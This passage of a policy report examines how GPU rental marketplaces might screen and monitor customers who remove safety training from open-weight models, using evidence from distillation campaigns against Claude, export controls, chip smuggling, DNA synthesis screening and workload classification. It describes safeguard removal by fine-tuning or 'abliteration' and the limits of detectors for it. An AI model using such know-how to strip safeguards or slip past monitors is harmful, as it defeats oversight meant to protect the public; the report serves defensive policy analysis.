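AI developers have started to verify the identity of some of their users. TechRadar reported in April 2026 that Anthropic would soon ask for identification before allowing access to certain capabilities of its Claude model, and that some users were worried about what would happen to their data. An outside company, Persona, collects and stores the documents and pictures, and Anthropic can consult them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

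Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI gives cybersecurity defenders who have verified their identity more help from GPT-5.5 with defensive work. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model, came with stronger verification and extra account controls, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows*.

Neither company assumes that a verified customer is safe. OpenAI still restricts requests that could lead to real harm, and Anthropic explains on its help page why it might ban somebody who has just passed the check. They can accept customers they are unsure of because the model stays on servers they control and they can cut off access later. A GPU marketplace can also close an account, but by then the renter may already have a copy of the altered model.

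Anthropic's experience also shows how many false accounts a determined group can open. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the companies had gone through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

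In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). By September it had named seven laboratories based in China, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added together. All these numbers come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026),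 Anthropic also cautions that it publishes the most notable cases, not typical ones.

The Anthropic case shows the weakness of unverified accounts, which most GPU marketplaces allow. The 24,000 figure is not a count of failed passport checks, because Anthropic published the February figures before the April report of its identity checks, and even afterwards it asked for documents only in a few situations.

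Anthropic caught these campaigns largely because of their size. In February the average was about 670 exchanges per account, and at the peak of Alibaba's campaign it was roughly 860 per account in a single day. Thousands of accounts sent similar prompts, and those attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and had synchronized timing. Someone removing a model's safeguards needs only one account and one job, so they leave no such pattern.

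Identity checks, like Latitude.sh's credit purchase, do more to stop someone who needs many accounts than someone who needs only one. If each verified identity cost $50 in money and effort, a network of 20,000 accounts would cost $1 million, but a person with one job to run could use their own passport.

Anthropic responded in part by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. This matters for GPU marketplaces because they would be most inclined to make exceptions for these same customers. If a platform waives a check for students or safety researchers, it has to verify that applicants belong to those groups, which can be harder than checking a passport.

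### What carries over to an hourly rental

A bank needs a licence, and a supervisor can inspect its files, fine it or close it. Its customers often stay for decades, so it has time to notice that a quiet account has changed hands and a reason to spend money on finding out who its customers are. A marketplace has no supervisor for this purpose and may deal with a customer for only an hour, so it has to learn nearly everything about them from the initial check. A voluntary scheme at small marketplaces is therefore unlikely to do better than the banks and incorporation firms in the experiments, many of which were legally required to ask who their customers were.

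In other ways a marketplace has the easier task. The experiments tested whether staff would bother to ask for identification, and most incorporation firms handled requests one email at a time. A marketplace can program its website not to release a large machine until the check is complete, so the decision isn't left to staff. Identifying the beneficial owners of company customers, which the banks did badly, remains a serious problem. A marketplace could reasonably start by requiring a named owner's own identity document and not accepting a representative's in its place.

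GPU rental screening fully shares the worst weakness of the shell-company rules, which is that an offender needs only one supplier that doesn't ask for identification. If a tenth of firms don't ask, an offender has to contact ten on average to find one. Cutting that share to one in a hundred raises the average only to a hundred emails, which one person can send in an afternoon. Making good marketplaces more careful therefore achieves less than bringing the careless ones up to a minimum standard.

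There are far fewer GPU marketplaces than incorporation firms, which makes a minimum standard more realistic. A regulator, or an industry group if there is no regulator, could copy Findley and colleagues' method by having testers open ordinary accounts at each marketplace several times a year to see what it asks for. Testers could also present specimen documents that the check ought to reject, which would fill the largest gap in the shell-company experiments. Publishing the results by name would give marketplaces some reason to care about them. The American firms in the first experiment took notice when an email mentioned the tax agency, but a poor score would probably worry a marketplace less if nobody could penalise it.

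## Screening for end use, and what export controls show

End-use screening means checking what a buyer intends to do with a product, which an identity check doesn't show. Exporters of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, have had to do this for decades, and their experience is the longest record of it. That record suggests that screening can make large, repeated purchases harder and more expensive but does little to prevent a single small one. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes only one small rental, so end-use screening would probably do little to prevent it.

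### How exporters screen an order

An American exporter first checks whether a product is on the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of controlled dual-use items. Whether the sale then needs a licence depends on the item's technical features, the destination, the parties and the planned use, as Kutz explained in *Military and Dual-Use Technology* (2009). Classifying the product barely helps a marketplace judge a GPU rental, because an H100 is the same chip whether a hospital or a fraudster is using it, and the marketplace hasn't seen the job when it takes the order. The closest substitute is to classify orders by size, as the memory threshold does.

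Next, the exporter checks the buyer against government lists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names five, which cover parties under sanctions, people who have lost their export privileges, military end users, companies the bureau considers a security risk, and companies whose legitimacy it could not confirm. For advanced chips, the exporter must also find out where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, according to *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, an alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Johnson reported that the November 2026 rule on remote access also requires data centres to look into who owns their customers. A marketplace could automate the list check and run it on a verified name in seconds, but it would rarely find a match.

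The exporter then asks, often in writing, what the buyer will do with the item. If a GPU platform asks the same question, a renter who plans to remove a model's safeguards can truthfully answer "fine-tuning a language model", as thousands of honest customers would. The platform could ask more specifically whether the job is meant to make a model stop refusing harmful requests, and the renter would then have to admit it or lie. Some hobbyists would probably admit it, and the platform would have to decide whether it objects.

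Exporters must also watch for warning signs, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business or a configuration unsuited to the stated location. An exporter that notices one must ask more questions. Exporters may not protect themselves by staying ignorant, for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. The bureau calls this self-blinding. A ban on self-blinding would suit GPU marketplaces, since a company that describes itself as only a venue has an incentive not to ask what customers plan to do with the GPUs.

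The warning signs are much less useful for small rentals. They depend on comparing the order with what a business like the customer's would normally need, and a private individual may have no business. Renting one GPU for an hour fits almost any explanation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers could check customers' stated uses against company records if export law comes to cover cloud access. They rate this check's effectiveness as low because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company with a plausible line of business. They would also limit it to customers who use a lot of computing, though they concede that some of the most worrying uses may not need an exceptional amount.

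If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies for one and waits. The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. That wait would be nearly 1,500 times as long as a one-hour job. The number of applications would also be unmanageable. A marketplace with 100,000 new customers a year, each applying once, would send the bureau more than three times as many applications as all exporters do now. The platform would therefore have to approve rentals itself, and quickly.

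After delivery, officials sometimes visit the buyer to check that the item is there and being used as promised. GPU rental has no equivalent. The chip never leaves the host, so finding it there doesn't show what a past renter did with it. The retrained model is a file, and the renter has copied it elsewhere by the time anyone could inspect the chip.

### Buying controlled goods under false names

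Kutz led a test of the early steps for the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Starting in 2008, GAO investigators posed as employees of a fake company and approached American manufacturers and distributors of sensitive military and dual-use goods. Of the twelve kinds of item they describe, they bought ten and borrowed one. They didn't buy the twelfth because it cost over $7,500, but the seller confirmed that they could have bought it without any verification. The purchases included a high-voltage switch that can help detonate a nuclear weapon, a sensor suitable for guided bombs, and a type of night-vision scope that American soldiers were using at the time. The prices Kutz gives for the ten purchases total $14,335.

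At least four sellers accepted a false written statement about the end use. One of them also ran a public-records check on the invented buyer and noticed nothing suspicious. Another company told GAO afterwards that the order had shown none of the official warning signs, and Kutz agreed. The investigators then mailed dummy versions of some items to a country known for passing goods on to terrorist groups and foreign governments. The parcels went through US customs without inspection.

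The sellers broke no law by failing to check, because export controls did not require a company selling within the United States to investigate the buyer. The company could still be liable if it knew or had reason to know that the item was going abroad. The purchases therefore tested voluntary screening, which makes them a good comparison for GPU marketplaces today. They can't give a failure rate, because GAO picked only twelve items and chose goods it knew foreign buyers wanted. But the controls did not stop these purchases, and there is no sign that they delayed them much or raised the price.

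Domestic sales are still a weak point. In November 2026, CBS News found that American companies with Chinese owners had obtained advanced NVIDIA chips and that some had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A rental rule that checked only foreign customers could have the same weakness, since a domestic customer could rent a machine and let somebody else use it.

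### AI chips smuggled to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of these chips into China in 2023, or possibly a few thousand. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

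To get that estimate, CNAS simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, a real cloud company outside China buys a large number and secretly sends some to China. CNAS based the size and number of these operations on press reports where it could. It also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which together implied a stock of around 100,000 chips, although such sellers' claims are unreliable.

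Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) also used two methods, the first starting with chips that had reportedly gone missing outside China and the second with the traders who sell them inside the country. The results were somewhat higher than those of CNAS. The second method borrows from the CNAS model, so the two estimates are not independent.

| Year | CNAS estimate of chips smuggled | Epoch AI estimate of chips smuggled |
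|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Hundreds, possibly low thousands | None |
| 2024 | About 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2025 | None | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |

Newer chips are more powerful, so Epoch AI also converts its totals into the equivalent number of H100s. Its median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter is discovered, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The known cases are also few and large. Of the alleged diversions Epoch AI lists, worth about 282,000 H100s, two cases that had not yet been proved in court account for some 252,000.

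On any of these estimates, the controls made the chips more expensive but did not stop the trade. Epoch AI reports that smuggled hardware can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one of its cases, the manufacturer's price was about $25,000 per chip, so a company buying 10,000 chips at double that price would pay an extra $250 million. By contrast, doubling the price of GPU rental would add only a few dollars to the cost of removing a small model's safeguards.

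The controls probably also limited how many chips Chinese companies got, since they would presumably have bought more if they could have done so openly. That matters to a government that wants to limit a rival's total computing power, because the rival may still be short of what it needs even if smugglers get 140,000 chips through. But a control that lets through even a tiny fraction of demand will not stop someone who needs one GPU for an hour.

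The largest prosecution began in March 2026, when the US government charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI notes that the indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth of them reached China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the charges, the men set up non-working replicas for inspectors after the real servers had gone. If this is true, the controls forced the men to spend time and money on a deception, and the inspections helped produce evidence against them, but servers still reached China.

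In December 2026, prosecutors unsealed charges against a Chinese electronics executive, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). They allege that he conspired to divert NVIDIA servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company and the other large case on Epoch AI's list. A cloud company makes a good front because it normally buys GPUs in bulk, so a large order raises no suspicion. GPU marketplaces would have the same difficulty screening a company that runs an uncensored chatbot, since its normal business could also hide harmful fine-tuning.

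Enforcement agencies have little money compared with the smugglers they pursue. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the bureau's annual budget for enforcing export controls was about $55 million. Removing a model's safeguards is much less profitable than smuggling, so fewer people would go to such lengths to get round a check. It is also a much smaller job, so they would have less need to.

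### Inspections, and the parts that reached Russia

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Only 54 of them, about 3%, took place before the goods shipped. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) found that such checks cover less than 1% of the items exported each year. The bureau objects that most American exports, including farm goods, are outside its authority or pose no security risk. That objection is reasonable. Licence applications are a better comparison, and there was roughly one check for every 17 of them, although some checks concern goods that don't need a licence.

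The audit concentrated on controls against Russia and Belarus. Over fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the bureau made 676 checks related mainly to those two countries, usually on buyers elsewhere who might pass goods on. It rated 544 favourable and 38 unfavourable. The other 94 were unverified because officials couldn't complete the check, for example when they couldn't find the company or it wouldn't cooperate. The checks did find problems, and the bureau cites the almost 20% that were unfavourable or unverified as evidence that the checks work. But staff targeted risky shipments, so the figure can't show how common diversion is. It also doesn't measure how much diversion the checks prevented.

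The auditors also found that staff chose shipments in different ways. Some looked into the parties' past violations, while others did not mention doing so consistently. One searched transactions up to a year old, and another went back five years. None of the eight specialists had done a formal risk assessment, and one had not heard of the bureau's main guidelines for picking targets. Like the banks' trouble in judging risky customers, this is a reason for marketplaces to prefer a mechanical rule.

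The bureau was often slow to act on what it found. Staff are supposed to put the parties to an unverified check on an internal watch list, so that later licence applications get more scrutiny. They did this promptly in 26 of the 94 cases, after more than a year in 23, and not at all in 15. Full investigations generally take four to five years. A late response can still be useful against a trading company that keeps placing orders, but it would be much less useful after a one-off GPU rental.

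The United States imposed strict controls on exports to Russia in February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) cites research by the KSE Institute, part of a Ukrainian university, which found that Russia's imports of goods it needs on the battlefield fell at first but had largely returned to their pre-war level by the end of 2023. Traders were sending the goods through other countries, including Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. Exports from four large American chip makers to countries on such routes rose substantially over the same period.

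The controls thus appear to have delayed Russia's supplies for less than two years, without stopping them. Their effect on price is harder to judge, but Russia very likely paid more for each part because intermediaries charge for their services. If the import totals are measured in money, higher prices would make the recovery look more complete than it was. The subcommittee blames weak enforcement more than the idea of export controls. It notes that the bureau had just 11 export control officers abroad, in nine countries, and did not require chip makers' compliance programmes to contain any specific elements.

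### Companies that make DNA to order

GPU marketplaces have more in common with companies that make synthetic DNA than with exporters of controlled goods, which often sell expensive equipment to other companies. Many DNA suppliers are small, a single order can be cheap, and nearly all the customers are honest. A biologist sends the supplier a genetic sequence over the internet, and the supplier makes the DNA and mails it. Many suppliers first compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and look more closely at the customer if they find a match.

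Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a test of this system in 2024. They ordered disguised fragments of a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The screening therefore failed to stop most of the orders it was meant to catch. The test doesn't show that anybody could start an epidemic this way, because the fragments were harmless by themselves and few people have the skill and equipment to turn such material into a working virus.

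This result is discouraging for GPU marketplaces because DNA suppliers have the easier job. A DNA order describes the product, so a supplier with good enough software could recognise a dangerous request before making anything. A GPU order specifies only a chip and perhaps a software template, which reveal almost nothing about the purpose. A DNA supplier also has time before posting the product to telephone the customer or ask a university to confirm that the work is genuine, whereas a rented GPU can be running within minutes.

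As with shell companies, a buyer can try another supplier, so careful suppliers lose business to careless ones. In 2024 the White House tried to change this with a plan to require federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. Universities and research funders could make a similar rule for GPU rental, which would give marketplaces a commercial reason to screen. The rule wouldn't stop offenders from using marketplaces that don't screen, but it might make those marketplaces less common.

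### The case for screening anyway

Supporters of export controls don't usually claim that the controls stop every sale. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is useful if it makes evasion harder, even if a determined buyer can get past it, and that several imperfect checks work better together. A smuggler has to pay intermediaries, set up companies and wait for goods to travel by an indirect route. Each extra person might make a mistake or talk to the police. Some buyers will decide evasion isn't worth the trouble.

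This argument is strongest for a purchase with many steps. Someone smuggling thousands of servers needs suppliers, shippers, warehouses and customers, and an investigator can start with any of them. A person who rents one GPU for an hour needs no accomplices. The check on that rental may be the only one the person faces, in which case no other check can make up for its weaknesses. Investigators have slightly more to investigate when the model is very large, because the renter has to keep renting machines to use it.

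Screening also creates evidence. In fiscal year 2025, the bureau's investigations led to the convictions of 65 people and companies and to prison terms totalling 2,668 months, though many of the offences had nothing to do with chips. False paperwork can itself be a crime. One defendant on the bureau's list received six months of home confinement and a $4,000 fine for one count of submitting false export documents, which had helped a group smuggle stolen vehicles. In an older case that Kutz describes, two people obtained high-voltage switches for Pakistan by falsely saying the switches were for medical use, and one of them went to prison for three years.

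The best reason for a marketplace to ask about end use is that the answer can later serve as evidence. The question will seldom expose a dangerous customer at the time. But if investigators trace a model used in a crime to a rental, a false answer under a verified name would make it hard for the renter to claim that the result was an accident. The record would also help honest customers. A researcher who had declared an experiment on removing safeguards could point to it if anyone later questioned the work.

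For this to work, the marketplace has to ask about the specific act on its form. Nearly everyone could truthfully answer a general question with "AI development", so it would produce no false statements to use as evidence. The marketplace could instead ask customers who rent large machines whether they intend to remove or weaken a model's refusals and, if so, why. It would also have to state in its terms what happens to people who answer yes. Turning them all away would penalise honesty, and the researchers among them would learn to give vaguer answers.

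The penalty for lying also matters. An exporter who files false documents can face prosecution, while a renter who misleads a marketplace mainly risks losing the account, unless the lie is part of another offence. A government could make it an offence to give a false end-use declaration for rentals above a certain size, which would cost much less than licensing those rentals. This might not deter someone already planning a serious crime, but it would probably have more effect on someone who wanted to sell access to an uncensored model and otherwise ran an ordinary business.

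### Whether delay matters when the job takes an hour

Suppose a marketplace holds each customer's first large order for three days while staff read the answers and check the documents. Three days is less than 2% of a six-month plan, and the customer can spend them on other preparations. Once the machine is running, fine-tuning may take an hour. The renter can then keep the altered model indefinitely and never needs approval to make it again.

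Export controls caused Russia more difficulty because its army uses up parts and has to keep replacing them. An AI company that buys smuggled chips will also want newer ones in a year or two. Each new purchase gives the authorities another chance to interfere. Someone who needs to run a fine-tuning job only once may face a short delay, but it won't be compounded by later ones.

A delay of a few days can still matter just after the release of a powerful open-weight model, while software companies are using it to fix flaws in their own products and nobody has yet published an uncensored copy. A hold might also deter people who act on impulse.

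The hold would also delay honest customers. If ten of a marketplace's 100,000 new renters were planning something harmful, a three-day hold on everyone would delay those ten by a total of 30 days and the other renters by a total of about 300,000 days. Applying the hold only to orders above the memory threshold would spare most honest customers and leave few enough held orders for staff to read.

A hold is also useful only if someone reviews the order during it. While an exporter waits for a licence, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the application, and in most cases they do. A small marketplace has no such experts to consult, and its own staff may not be able to tell a sensible research plan from an invented one. Unless it can arrange a proper review, it would do better to record the customer's answers and start the machine immediately.

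## Monitoring what rented GPUs are used for

Once a machine is running, a platform can compare the job with the customer's description of it, which could in principle catch a renter who passed the identity check but lied about what the job was for. But the records a platform can easily collect mostly show a job's size and type. To learn its purpose, the platform would usually have to read the customer's code and data, which most platforms promise not to do.

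In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe what compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power, can observe about their customers. They drew on providers' privacy policies and on six interviews with large and small providers. They wanted to help governments oversee the biggest AI developers, so they could ignore the vast majority of jobs as too small to matter. Safeguard removal is nearly always one of those small jobs, so their fairly optimistic conclusions don't apply to it.

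### What the platform and the host can see

A company that rents out machines in its own data centre is both platform and host. On a peer-to-peer marketplace, the platform has the customer's account and the host has the machine, so neither has access to both.

Every platform's billing records show which chips a customer rented, how many, when and for how long. Heim and colleagues consider these records very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. The host also knows the hours, but not necessarily who the renter is. Encryption doesn't hide any of this, and privacy law generally lets a company keep the records it needs to bill customers. Billing records can show that somebody rented enough memory for a model the size of Kimi K3, but not whether they were removing its safeguards or using it to translate contracts.

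Readings of processor and memory use are more detailed. They include how hard each chip is working, how full its memory is and how much power it draws. Operators collect them to find faults and waste. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) used such readings to work out whether chip speed or memory speed was limiting a job, and how evenly the job loaded its chips. This information helps customers choose the right size of machine and helps operators plan for power and heat, and neither needs to know what the job is for.

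Runpod's privacy policy allows it to collect technical data and usage metrics about customers' jobs, according to ConductAtlas' *Data Collection from GPU Workloads*. However, Runpod forbids its hosts from analysing renters' usage patterns, so it would have to do the analysis itself or change the rule. It would also have to trust the hosts, because commercial GPUs have no tamper-evident way of recording their use, as *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out.

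Network traffic also shows how much data enters and leaves the machine and which addresses it connects to. Providers often meter the volume because they charge for it. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB, so a 16 GB download followed an hour later by a 16 GB upload suggests that somebody fetched a model, changed it and saved the result. Harmless fine-tuning, such as a hospital adapting a model to its own notes, would produce the same pattern. Nearly all websites now encrypt their traffic, so the platform may be able to tell that the machine contacted Hugging Face but not which model it downloaded. A host can see the same information through its own internet connection.

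Some platforms reserve the right to ask users for more information. GPUhub's custom instance agreement lets the company demand details such as IP addresses and domains, and cut off the internet access of a user who withholds them or refuses an inspection. In Europe, an IP address can count as personal data, so a platform there needs a legal basis for logging connections and has to limit how long it keeps the logs.

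A container starts from a software image, which is a package of software. The platform has to know which image to load, and the host's machine has to download it. An image built around a published safeguard-removal tool would be strong evidence that the renter was removing a model's safeguards, and a platform could check for one without opening any of the customer's files. But many renters start with a general-purpose image and install what they need afterwards. A customer's private image may also contain confidential software, and unpacking it would be much like reading the customer's files.

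The customer's files would reveal the most, since they include the model, the training examples and the code. According to Heim and colleagues, providers typically can't inspect this material, by design, and they don't access customers' data without permission except when this is necessary to keep the system working or required by law. A host may still be physically able to look, whatever it has promised. Under European law, a company that processes personal data on a customer's behalf may generally do so only on the customer's instructions, so a hospital could not easily use a platform that routinely read its patients' notes.

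A less intrusive option is to compare files with digital fingerprints of known harmful datasets, without reading anything that doesn't match. This might catch someone using one of the 398 public collections of toxic material that Lin and colleagues found. It would also flag safety researchers, who can use the same lists of harmful requests to teach models to refuse.

Confidential computing may soon prevent both the platform and the host from checking a customer's files, including the training data, though billing records would still exist. It keeps code and data encrypted in a protected part of the chip while the job runs, so that even the machine's owner can't read them. NVIDIA's H100 has this feature, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes growing adoption by the major clouds.

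Heim and colleagues hope that the same technology will eventually let customers prove particular facts about a job, such as which dataset they used, without revealing anything else. Jin and colleagues explain that this is difficult for large models because they need more memory than the protected area offers. Their own system works within this limit by checking a sample of small blocks of the training run. Purely mathematical proofs avoid the memory problem but are extremely slow. One system that Jin and colleagues cite adds up to 15 minutes to the time a 13-billion-parameter model takes to produce a single word fragment.

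### Adding up the computing

Compute accounting means estimating how many arithmetic operations a customer's jobs have used. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula:

operations = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform each second under ideal conditions, and utilization is the share of that speed it reaches. Active seconds are the time the chip spends working. If the provider can't measure utilization, it can assume a typical value or estimate it from the chip's power draw.

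The longest removal that Feng and colleagues recorded took 1.83 GPU-hours, or about 6,600 seconds on one H200. That chip has the same peak speed as an H100, about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At an assumed utilization of 40%, the job comes to:

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 6,600 × 1 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

The US government's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, about 38 million times as many. Heim and colleagues estimate that such a run would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. Using this report's figure for peak speed, the same formula gives closer to 38,000. A provider would almost certainly notice a customer renting either number of chips.

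A provider can use the chips and hours on a customer's bill to calculate the most computing the customer could have done, without measuring utilization. This upper limit is low enough to rule out frontier training for nearly all customers, but almost never low enough to rule out safeguard removal.

Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the computing that cloud companies supply to each customer, with reports twice a year. They rate these audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and would limit them to heavy users in high-risk places. Reports twice a year are frequent enough to enforce a cap on a foreign company's total computing, but a report on a one-hour job could arrive months after the renter had left with the altered model.

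Accounting is more useful for the largest open-weight models, which occupy many GPUs whenever they run. If a customer says they need ten H200s for a two-day experiment and is still using them heavily three weeks later, the platform has a reason to ask what changed. The explanation may well be innocent, but asking takes little effort, and the platform already has the records.

### How accurately software can classify a job

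Workload classification identifies the type of job from measurements such as power and memory use. Heim and colleagues divide AI work into designing a model, training it, enhancing it (which includes fine-tuning) and putting it to use. They expect a frontier training run to stand out because it keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of communication between them and little external traffic. A fine-tuning job on one GPU lacks that scale and involves no communication between chips.

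Researchers have had good results with smaller jobs too. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether classifiers could tell which of 26 types of neural network a job was training from about a minute of readings from each GPU, such as temperature, memory and power. The data came from 3,430 jobs on a university computing cluster. A standard method was right 93% of the time when the minute came from the middle of the job, but at most 83% when it came from the start. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because loading and preparing data looks much the same for every network. A platform that wanted to stop a job early would therefore have to rely on a less accurate classification.

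Heim and colleagues cite other work on the same data that reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but they doubt that a commercial platform would match that. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few hardware set-ups, whereas real customers use more varied software and hardware. Heim and colleagues also warn that a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

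More recently, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electric current that GPUs drew while running 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From five-second recordings, their method distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it. The method needs a physical probe on the machine. That might be practical in a few large data centres under an international agreement, but a marketplace would need probes on thousands of machines, some of them in people's homes.

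None of these results shows whether a marketplace could tell harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning. The MIT classifiers identify the type of network, which would be the same for a hospital and a fraudster fine-tuning the same model. Gargiulo and Kulp's method identifies training, which both would be doing. If 20,000 of a platform's 100,000 jobs were fine-tuning, and 100 of those were harmful, a perfect training detector would flag all 20,000, and only 0.5% of those alerts would concern a harmful job. The detector might also miss direct editing of a model's weights.

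### Why a weakened model doesn't reveal the motive

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training by accident, so even if the platform could test every model that left its machines, it couldn't safely conclude that a renter whose model had stopped refusing harmful requests intended this.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models on two popular collections of everyday questions and answers, with safety-related material already removed. They gave each model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled. Fine-tuning substantially increased the number in every case. The effect was much smaller when they trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that the datasets' answers, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused most of the increase.

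Chance also affected the results. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests after one run and 82% after another. The deliberately modified models that Sokhansanj tested complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average. The comparison is rough because the requests and models were different, but a platform that looked only at compliance could easily mistake one of these accidents for deliberate removal of safeguards.

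Publicly shared models vary just as confusingly. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight public relatives of a small Llama model with its official safety-trained version and found that they scored 4.9 points lower for safety on average. One of the eight was the base model from before safety training, and without it the average drop is about 3.1 points. A version adapted for writing code lost 3.1 points, while one labelled "abliterated", the usual name for a model with its refusals edited out, lost only 1.9. Another scored 6.2 points higher. In a second family of models, there was no average drop in safety.

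Han and Takahashi deliberately included some unsafe models, so these averages don't measure how often accidents happen. The individual scores are more useful here because they show that a safety test can rank an ordinary coding model below one that was deliberately altered. A platform could reduce this confusion by also testing the original model and looking for a very large change, but Fraser and colleagues' results suggest that accidental changes can be large too.

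Some people also remove safeguards on purpose for good reasons. Much of the evidence on the cost of removal comes from researchers who did it themselves, including Volkov, Young, and Hossain and colleagues. On a rental platform, Hossain and colleagues' repeated attacks on 21 models would look like unusually persistent misuse. Fraser and colleagues produced 150 fine-tuned versions of their models to study how safety declines. A monitor that recognised every weakened model would probably flag such researchers more often than anyone else. The platform would then have to ask them what they were doing, which it could have asked before the job started.

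### Services that run the fine-tuning themselves

Managed fine-tuning services are in a much better position to monitor use. The customer uploads training examples and chooses some settings, and the company runs the job. OpenAI offers this for some of its models, and Jin and colleagues report that customers have used its service to fine-tune hundreds of thousands of models. With a closed model, the customer never receives the weights and can use the fine-tuned model only through the company's servers.

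Such a company can filter the training data before the job, test the new model afterwards, and monitor the requests people send it. A GPU marketplace normally can't do any of these things.

Detection is hard even with access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI system all three and asked it to score how risky each fine-tuning job was. They tested it on eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones, auditing each job 20 times with each set of tools. With all the tools, it caught 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. When it could read only the training examples, it caught 23.1% at the same threshold.

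| Wrongly flagged harmless jobs | Harmful jobs caught with all tools |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 56.2% |
| 5% | 60.1% |

The harmful jobs were ones that basic content filters had missed, so the system would presumably catch more of the cruder attempts. It also relied on Claude Sonnet 4, and a newer model might well do better. But Egler and colleagues audited harmless jobs only 100 times with each set of tools, so a 1% error rate means one wrong flag, and the true rate could easily be several times higher. Some of the harmless jobs had also weakened the model slightly by accident, and the system had trouble telling these from attacks.

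A marketplace could offer a managed service, in which it does the technical work for the customer, alongside its bare machines. Many honest customers only want the finished model and might welcome this. Those with confidential data might refuse, and someone planning misuse would choose the bare machine. The managed service would therefore help mainly if the marketplace screened customers who rented large bare machines more closely. It could then reserve its identity checks and questions for people who needed full control, and let everyone else use the managed service with less paperwork.

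### Why most alerts would be false

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A platform runs 100,000 jobs a month, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 90% of the harmful jobs and wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,900. That sounds like a good detector, and it is far better than anything a marketplace could build from power and memory readings today. It produces 90 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones:

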